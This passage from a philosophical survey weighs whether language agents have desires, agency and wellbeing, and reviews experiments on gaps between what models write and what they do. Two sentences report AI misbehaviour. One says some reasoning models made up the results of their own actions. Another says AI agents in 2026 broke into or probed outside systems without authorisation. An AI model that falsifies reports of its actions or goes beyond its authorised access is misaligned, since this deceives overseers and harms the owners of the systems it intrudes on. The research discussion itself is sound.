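In a reply, *The Agency in Language Agents* (2024), Butlin grants that the Smallville characters are agents but doubts that they desire anything. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he thinks their memories and reflections let them learn systematically which outputs serve their goals. His clearest case is Reflexion, a kind of language agent designed to evaluate its own attempts and use what it learns. He treats a chatbot with no fine-tuning as a borderline case, because it may be able to learn from its prompt. This view is more generous to such systems than his earlier paper. It also implies that an agent can learn in the relevant way without any change to the network's parameters.

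His doubts about desire come from the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he finds turned off. Radioman doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about radios being on. His state combines with his beliefs to cause action, but he doesn't seem to have any reason to turn on radios. So a desire must involve more than a state that leads to goal-directed behaviour.

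The slides give two further requirements from Butlin's reply. The system has to use the desire in practical reasoning, where choosing an action counts as a success or failure depending on whether the action serves the goal. It also has to acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. People do this when frustration leads them to give up one of two conflicting aims, or when they reflect on what they want. Butlin thinks it is an open question whether language models have learned practical reasoning while learning to predict text. But he thinks the Smallville characters fail the coherence requirement, because their designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories.

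Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a similar problem about compulsive desires. They suggest that a language agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it chose the action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. But Radioman could meet this condition. If his radio needs batteries, he might work out that he should go to the shop and buy some. The suggestion explains why he is attracted to buying batteries, given his basic goal, but the goal itself is what is strange about him.

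Butlin is probably right that something more is needed, but his requirement about coherence may describe mature human desires better than desire in general. A newborn baby wants milk before it has revised any of its desires. We would learn more from seeing what an agent does when its goals conflict. Suppose the couple ask for a table at eight, and the file also contains a request to get them to the theatre by half past seven. A system that asks which they would prefer is treating the two goals as parts of one plan, while one that requests the table and orders the taxi to the theatre is more like Radioman. Letting an agent revise its list of goals is not difficult to engineer, but getting it to revise them sensibly is harder.

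### Things that are up to a system

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, require more than Butlin's minimal agency, but not desires. They want a threshold that people and higher animals can pass, without assuming that an agent must be alive or conscious. For them, agents are systems that "things can be up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair.

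What is up to an agent depends on its accessible history, its adaptive repertoire and its external environment. Its accessible history is what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its adaptive repertoire is the set of ways it can interact with its surroundings, which it can add to by learning. The agent's actions can change all three, so two cats that start out alike will gradually become different. Someone who knows cats can predict roughly what a particular cat will do with a glass, but not exactly, because nobody knows everything that has happened to it.

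An agent must also be able to form goals beyond the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that wants food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then start trying to crack open everything it comes across. Bacteria would fail this test. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that single-celled organisms keep themselves going, but that their reactions seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism they are and not on what they have learned.

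They conclude that current language models aren't agents yet. Developers prepare models for particular uses and decide what they should learn and how. But the monkey also learned from others to use stones, and, as with goals, the source of a lesson doesn't determine whose it is now. The requirement to form new goals is harder to meet. A booking agent that tries half past eight when eight is full is only using a new means to the same end. But it might find in its records that one restaurant releases cancelled tables at five o'clock, and start checking there every day at five. If it then began looking for similar patterns at other restaurants, it would have a new goal because of its own history.

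Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think the Smallville characters fit their model, but only inside the simulation. Even there, the characters sometimes retrieve the wrong memory or make up events. Coscientist, a system by Boiko and colleagues, works in the real world. When asked to run a particular chemical reaction, it searched the web for suitable conditions and later ran the reaction in a laboratory. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil consider Coscientist more of a tool than an agent because it lacks an individual history that shapes its goals. They suggest combining its access to the world with the memory of the Smallville characters.

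They care most about whether we can trust such systems. Trusting a person, unlike relying on a machine, includes expecting them to understand why something is wrong. If language models were agents like us, we could give them responsibilities and let them work unsupervised. If they only have some agent-like qualities, we should keep checking their work and maintain safeguards. Meeting the threshold would affect what we can expect of a system, but it wouldn't by itself show that the system matters morally. A cat that pushes glasses off tables is an agent on this view, but it matters morally mainly because it can suffer.

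### Whether it matters to the agent

If a language agent really wants a table, failing to get one might be bad for the agent as well as for the couple. That depends on what makes a life go well, and *AI Wellbeing* considers three answers. Hedonists say it is pleasure, and language agents probably have none if pleasure is a conscious feeling. On desire theories, it is getting what one wants, so an agent that wants a table is better off if it gets one. On objective list theories, it is having certain good things, such as knowledge and achievements. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saves instructions for each item it learns to make and uses them to make harder ones, which looks like a kind of achievement.

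Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini leave open whether language agents are conscious, but argue that things could be good or bad for them even if they aren't. Many people would disagree. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a being that behaves just like a person and gets what it wants, but has no experiences. Then they give it one unchanging experience, of a plain white visual field. It would be odd if the white field suddenly made the being's successes good for it, so they conclude that consciousness can't be a general condition for wellbeing that is separate from particular goods like pleasure or achievement. Somebody could reply that satisfying a desire is good only if the desire is connected to experience in some way, and that the white field doesn't supply this connection. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that most theories of desire don't require one.

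This makes the disagreement about desire more important. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin concludes that existing language agents probably have no desires, and so have no wellbeing on desire-based theories, though future systems might. His argument doesn't directly affect objective list theories, because Voyager could still achieve things. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer desire theories partly because they think what is good for someone should appeal to that person. If Voyager doesn't want anything, it is hard to see how its diamond tools could be good for it.

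Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it would be reasonable to put the probability that some AI system has wellbeing at 10% or more, though they don't claim to have proved that any does. They think this probability is enough to require extreme caution. In their comparison, nobody should press a button that pays ten dollars if there is a 10% chance that it tortures a real person rather than a convincing dummy.

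This comparison makes the stakes look higher than the argument supports. Pressing the button is wrong because torture is so bad that even a small chance of it outweighs ten dollars. But the argument from desires shows at most that a language agent can fail to get what it wants. A 10% chance of that is still a reason not to build thousands of agents and give them impossible goals for fun, though it isn't much of a reason to stop asking one for a table on a busy Saturday. The couple would benefit from the meal, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object to lowering an agent's wellbeing only when nobody benefits enough to make up for it.

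## What experiments show about saying and doing

A booking agent might write "They're full at eight, so I should try half past eight" and then request eight o'clock again. Someone who read only that sentence would think the agent was doing well. If this happened often, we would have little reason to think that what the agent writes is connected to what it does. Sellars thought a speaker must be able to get from "I'll ring them now" to picking up the phone, and Anscombe expected an agent's reasons to constrain what the agent does. Researchers can test whether models meet similar conditions.

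Most experiments measure only whether a model's words match its actions. Words can match actions without guiding them, just as a forecast can match the rain without causing it. To show that a model's words guide its actions, researchers have to change what it writes and see whether it then acts differently.

### Knowing which button to press

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a bandit problem. The prompt describes a room with several coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around a fixed average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. It could keep pressing the best button it has found, but an untried one might give more.

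A standard method for such problems gives each button a score:

score = average payment so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed this button. A button pressed four times out of eleven, with an average reward of 0.49, scores 0.49 + 1.10 = 1.59. The bonus shrinks as n grows. For an untried button n is zero, and the method treats its score as infinite, so the player tries every button before repeating any.

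The researchers asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the scores and press the button with the highest score. It made 3,200 decisions over 64 games. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the right button the highest score, even if some of the arithmetic was wrong.

In the 2026 version of Schmied and colleagues' paper, the model reasoned correctly and pressed the right button in 21.6% of all decisions. In 58.1%, it reasoned correctly but pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, and in 10.6% it reasoned correctly but pressed something else. These figures add up to about 90% correct reasoning, although the paper's text gives 87%. With either total, the model pressed the right button only about a quarter of the time when it reasoned correctly. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap.

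In one example, the model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores, then that green had the highest score, and it pressed green. Its action matched the last thing it wrote, but it had drawn the wrong conclusion from its own scores. In Sellars's terms, the failure was in a move within language, not in an exit transition. This is only one example, and the published counts don't separate the two kinds of failure.

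*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) also suggests that the knowing-doing gap has several causes. It reports that the gap was the main source of error for every strong system tested, including a reasoning model. Some systems failed to combine facts, some followed irrelevant cues, and some chose the wrong next sub-goal. A system that can't combine facts into a decision doesn't really know what to do, even if it knows all the facts.

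Schmied and colleagues then tried outcome training on two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The reward was the value the chosen button returned, with a penalty of 5 if the output didn't name a valid button. Both models earned more reward after training. The smaller one also tried more of the buttons and became less likely to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history. At noughts and crosses, the smaller model's average result against an opponent who moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 is a loss.

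The researchers conclude that outcome training narrows the knowing-doing gap. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap in the largest model but trained the two smaller ones, and after training they reported earnings and exploration, not how often correct reasoning led to the right button. A model could earn more because its reasoning had improved, even if it ignored that reasoning as often as before.

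They also trained a model on examples of an expert using the scoring method, and it then did about as well as the expert. So rewarding results isn't the only way to get a model to follow the method.

*PaperGuide* (2026) measures the gap between reasoning and choice in a similar game with three buttons. When its reasoning was correct, PaperGuide-7B, a small model for reading research papers, made the right choice 50.3% of the time. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of about the same size, was 41.6%. But both models reasoned correctly in fewer than one decision in five, so these results provide little evidence about models that reason well.

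Tool use is closer to the restaurant booking. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests whether models correctly judge that a task needs a tool and whether they then act correctly. It takes the percentage of cases in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracts the percentage in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that all required a tool, the difference was 42.58 percentage points for a large Qwen3 model and 1.96 for the version that reasons before it answers.

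This is good evidence that the gap can shrink a great deal, but the subtraction can hide errors. A model that judged correctly but acted wrongly in 20% of cases, and did the reverse in 18%, would score 2, even though its judgements and actions did not match in 38% of cases.

There is also some evidence that words guide actions. The largest Gemma model, given ten buttons to choose from, tried about 65% of them when it wrote out its reasoning first and about 25% when it had to answer immediately. This shows that writing changes what the model does, but it doesn't prove that the content of the writing matters, because each extra token also lets the network do more computation.

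*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* describes a model that read the state of a simulated household almost perfectly but often chose the wrong action. Stating the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points, and adding more facts did not have the same effect. The right words apparently helped this model act, as an exit transition requires, but it couldn't reliably work them out from the facts.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, also looked inside the network. Their agents moved around simple grids described in text. The researchers' probes often found information about the task more reliably than the agents' moves reflected it. But a probe can find information that the network never uses, and the researchers acknowledge that their measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

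### Running out of stock

Gemma 2 is old and fairly small, so newer models might not have the problem. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 on a longer task. Each model managed the stock of an imaginary electronics importer for 26 weeks, in 50 scenarios. Sea freight cost $4 a unit and took three weeks. Air freight cost $15, and every unit that customers wanted but couldn't get cost $20.

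Six conditions, including the state of the port and the health of a supplier, could change, and the models saw only unreliable signs of them. Every week, each model had to write down what it thought was happening before it could place an order, so the researchers could grade its diagnosis separately from its order.

They compared the models with two programs. The simple one ignores the signs and always orders enough to reach a fixed level. The sophisticated one gets the same information as the models and calculates how likely each hidden problem is. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest of its options. A model scores 0 if it matches the simple program and 1 if it matches the sophisticated one. For example, if the programs spent $10,000 and $6,000, a model that spent $7,520 would score 0.62, and one that spent $10,920 would score −0.23.

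Those were the highest and lowest of the four models' scores, and two models did worse overall than the program that ignores the signs. Yet all four named 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week of when the problems started. The two with the lowest scores were slightly faster at naming them.

In some of the failures, a model seems to recognize a problem but not act on it. In scenarios with long port delays, 34–43% of the weeks in which a model correctly identified a problem still ended with the importer out of stock. But the two models with the worst scores ran out least often in those weeks. They acted on what they had written, but their records suggest that they overpaid for protection against shortages.

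Deb and Krishnan acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours the sophisticated program, which has the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the models get only a description in words. A model can also identify a problem without knowing what to do about it. Stopping orders until a congested port clears is a tempting but costly mistake, because orders placed during the delay arrive as it ends. A model that writes "the port is congested" and stops ordering has acted on what it wrote, but has chosen the wrong action.

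### Professed values

People often doubt someone's sincerity if she says she values one thing but keeps choosing another. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested ten models for this mismatch. They gave the models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and then 3,000 dilemmas based on Reddit posts, with multiple-choice answers that each stood for a different value. They also gave the questionnaire and about a hundred of the dilemmas to each of 47 people.

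The correlation between the values that models endorsed and the values they chose was 0.32 on average, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For people it was 0.41. So a questionnaire is a poor way to predict what a model will choose, but it isn't much better for people, and that isn't taken as evidence that people aren't agents. Each correlation also rests on only ten pairs of numbers, so the difference between models and people may be due to chance. The study compares two kinds of answer, since neither the models nor the people had to live with what they chose.

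The models' choices across the 3,000 dilemmas were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, while people's choices varied enormously. Such close agreement suggests that the models had similar training. That wouldn't make their choices insincere, but the choices would tell us more about the training than about any one model.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had models write their own advice. For each of 4,941 dilemmas, GPT-4o rated which of the ten values the advice should encourage. It then wrote two replies to the user, one immediately and one after four steps of explicit reasoning. Other language models judged which values each reply supported. On a scale where random answers score about 0.30, the match between ratings and replies was 0.45 without reasoning and 0.42 with it. On a sample of 500 dilemmas, reasoning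 also lowered the match for small Llama and Qwen models but slightly raised it for Gemini 3 Flash.

Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that looks principled but doesn't bring the model's actions into line with its values. Their interpretation is less certain than their measurements. GPT-4o often mentioned power or achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice, and the measure counts a missing value as neutral. Leaving them out might be a failure to follow through, but it might also be good judgement. Someone advising a friend about a new job may wonder whether it would impress people and sensibly decide not to mention that.

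It is still odd that reasoning helped so much with tool calls but not here. This may be because developers can easily reward a model for calling a tool when it needs one, but have little reason to reward it for giving advice that matches its earlier ratings. If so, reasoning and action may be closely linked only where training has strengthened the link.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) comes closer to testing commitment. It checks whether models reason consistently within a single school of ethics when only the prompt's framing of a dilemma changes. Contradiction rates ranged from near zero to 78%. A rate of 78% supports Keshet's complaint that models don't stand by their moral claims, but a rate near zero doesn't, so he would need another argument to show that no model of this kind can stick to a moral view.

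### Using the abilities it has

A model might fail at a task because it can't do it, or because it doesn't make the effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

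Suppose the goal is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Picking two at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model could average 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, but its towers average only 16.4 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.4 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.7. A less capable model that could average only 16 cm, and reaches that average, scores (16 − 15) / (16 − 15) = 1, although its towers are shorter.

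The researchers asked models to build a tower of blocks in a simulated world, and estimated what each model could do by giving it parts of the task separately. Measurements in this world are unreliable, so a careful builder measures each block several times. Every model took fewer measurements when it needed the heights to build a tower than when its whole task was to find one block's height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, added "for now, I'll proceed", and built a worse tower than it could have.

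Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, on four tasks with three to five blocks. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still didn't use its full abilities. For an interpretivist, the consistency of the models' ranking matters more than the scores. The ranking stayed roughly the same from task to task, and it was mostly similar in another test, where a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up.

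These models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models often made up the results of their own actions. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its outputs short may take few measurements because it is pursuing brevity as well as height, rather than because it has too little purpose.

A high score wouldn't show much about the higher grades of agency either. A very short program that measured every block a hundred times and stacked the two tallest would score 1. Like a chess program, it would pursue its goal as hard as it could without needing the higher grades of agency.

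A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), changed an agent's surroundings in controlled ways. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks in which it had to reach one goal to reach another. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. Its apparent goal was therefore fairly robust, but less robust than one would want in an agent that reads messages from strangers.

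### Preferences

An agent with stable preferences should want roughly the same things whatever its task. Its preferences should also be coherent. If it would rather sit by the window than at the bar, and on the terrace than by the window, it should prefer the terrace to the bar. If it preferred the bar to the terrace instead, somebody could charge it a pound to move from the bar to the window, another to move to the terrace, and a third to move back to the bar. It would have paid three pounds to return to its original seat, and would be willing to pay for the same moves again.

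*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that language models have largely coherent preferences when they choose between pairs of outcomes, and that more capable models are more coherent. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan et al., 2025) reported that measured preferences shift with the way researchers word and present the questions. Both findings can be true, because a model can rank a hundred outcomes coherently under one wording and just as coherently, but in a different order, under another. An interpretivist, however, needs preferences that stay the same when the questions are reworded.

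Many studies compare the values a model endorses in general with its choices in particular situations, and make it pick one of two options each time. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also tests models with neutral options. When models can stay neutral about their general values, weak preferences drop out, and the remaining ones match their choices much better. When they can also stay neutral in the particular situations, many keep answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the match falls to around zero or below. So a published figure for the gap between a model's stated values and its choices partly reflects the format of the test.

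Models' choices may be more informative when they have consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models from ten providers perform the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences. Among questions, for example, they preferred explaining concepts and troubleshooting. This is better evidence of preference than a questionnaire, and Frankish's chat game doesn't predict it, since a good reply would be a good move whichever task a model chose. But it is unclear whether a model gives up anything by doing a task, as a person who volunteers to wash up gives up part of her evening.

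In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Tagliabue and Dung compared what models said about conversation topics with the topics they chose while moving around a virtual environment, where some choices carried costs and rewards. The models' statements correlated reliably with their choices, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. Answers to a wellbeing questionnaire changed with the wording of the prompt, and Tagliabue and Dung were unsure whether they had measured wellbeing. The correlations are still evidence that what a model says it prefers can be related to what it chooses.

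### Longer tasks

Goldstein and Levinstein worried that a model's apparent goals might be a patchwork that changes with the prompt. A model with such goals would probably fail at long tasks, since a system can't finish hours of work if it keeps losing track of its goal.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs, and the model may take more or less time. In May 2026 METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR warned that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks, and it didn't consider its June results robust. These results are therefore better evidence that models can keep pursuing a goal through long tasks than of exactly how long those tasks can be.

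Tasks with less definite goals are harder. Deb and Krishnan describe an earlier benchmark in which models ran a vending machine over two thousand messages and eventually lost coherence, though not because they had run out of room for their records. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

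Two papers are too few to show what such agents can do in general. The rejections are also better evidence about the quality of the research than about agency, because people who act deliberately often do bad research. But the study does show that the agents could carry out a long series of steps toward a result without producing one that experts would accept, a difference that a task with a fixed test can hide.

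In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into or probed outside systems without authorisation. This is evidence that they can pursue a goal persistently, but not that the goal was their own.

### What each position can make of the results

| Result | Position it supports | Position it troubles |
|---|---|---|
| Schmied and colleagues: correct scores, wrong button | Fluency doesn't entail agency | That a good explanation is good evidence of good action |
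| *From Knowing to Acting*: almost no net gap in a model that reasons first | Fluency is a resource for acting, and perhaps a stage toward it | That models can never act on their own judgements |
| Deb and Krishnan: good diagnoses, expensive orders | Competence at describing a problem is separate from competence at solving it | That being able to name a problem is most of what an agent needs |
| Huang and colleagues: professed values predict choices poorly | Neither side, since people do little better | That we can learn what a model wants by asking it |
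| *Incoherent by Design?*: up to 78% contradictions | Keshet's view that models aren't committed to what they output | Interpretivism about the moral beliefs of the models that do this |
| Everitt and colleagues: similar rankings across tasks | Interpretivism about goals in the prompt | That apparent goals are only a patchwork |
| *AI Revealed Preferences*: similar choices of task | Interpretivism about preferences | That a model has only one basic desire |
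| METR: long tasks completed | A modest grade of agency | That present models aren't agents of any grade |

The knowing-doing gap is a problem for critics who cite it as proof that models only talk, because saying that a model knows what to do but doesn't do it credits the model with knowledge. Critics can avoid this by using Stalnaker's definition, on which believing something includes being disposed to act on it. On this definition, a model that writes that it should try the red button but never presses it doesn't believe that it should. It has only produced the right words, as critics have always said fluent systems do.

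But the same definition also helps interpretivists. Someone who says she should stop smoking and then lights a cigarette is still an agent. We explain what she does by her desire for the cigarette, and we can predict that she will light another after dinner. The largest Gemma model was similarly predictable, since it favoured buttons that had already paid well. An interpretivist can say that it wanted reliable payments, whatever it wrote about the scoring method. Behaviour that no set of beliefs and desires helps to predict would be stronger evidence against interpretivism about a model, but none of these studies found that models generally behaved that way.

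The best support for the rehearsal reply is evidence that a model's words can change its actions, such as the 16 points that came from stating a sub-goal. If the words had no effect on its actions, tools would let the model act, but its words would play no part in what it did. The evidence for such an effect is still thin, and it doesn't show that the words mean anything to the model.

Some philosophers would hold their positions whatever the experiments showed. Searle would still see only symbol manipulation, Barandiaran and Almendros would still require a system that maintains itself, and Fenoglio would still say that behaviour can't show that a system is accountable. Block's lookup machine could also pass all of these tests. These philosophers could be right, but they can't use a model's bad performance as evidence for their views, since good performance wouldn't have counted against them.

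Experiments could do more to undermine other critics' positions. Tiehen said what behaviour would count against his view, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye define implicit intention in a way that makes it depend on what happens inside the network. Butlin would want to know how developers had trained a model as well as how it did on the tests.
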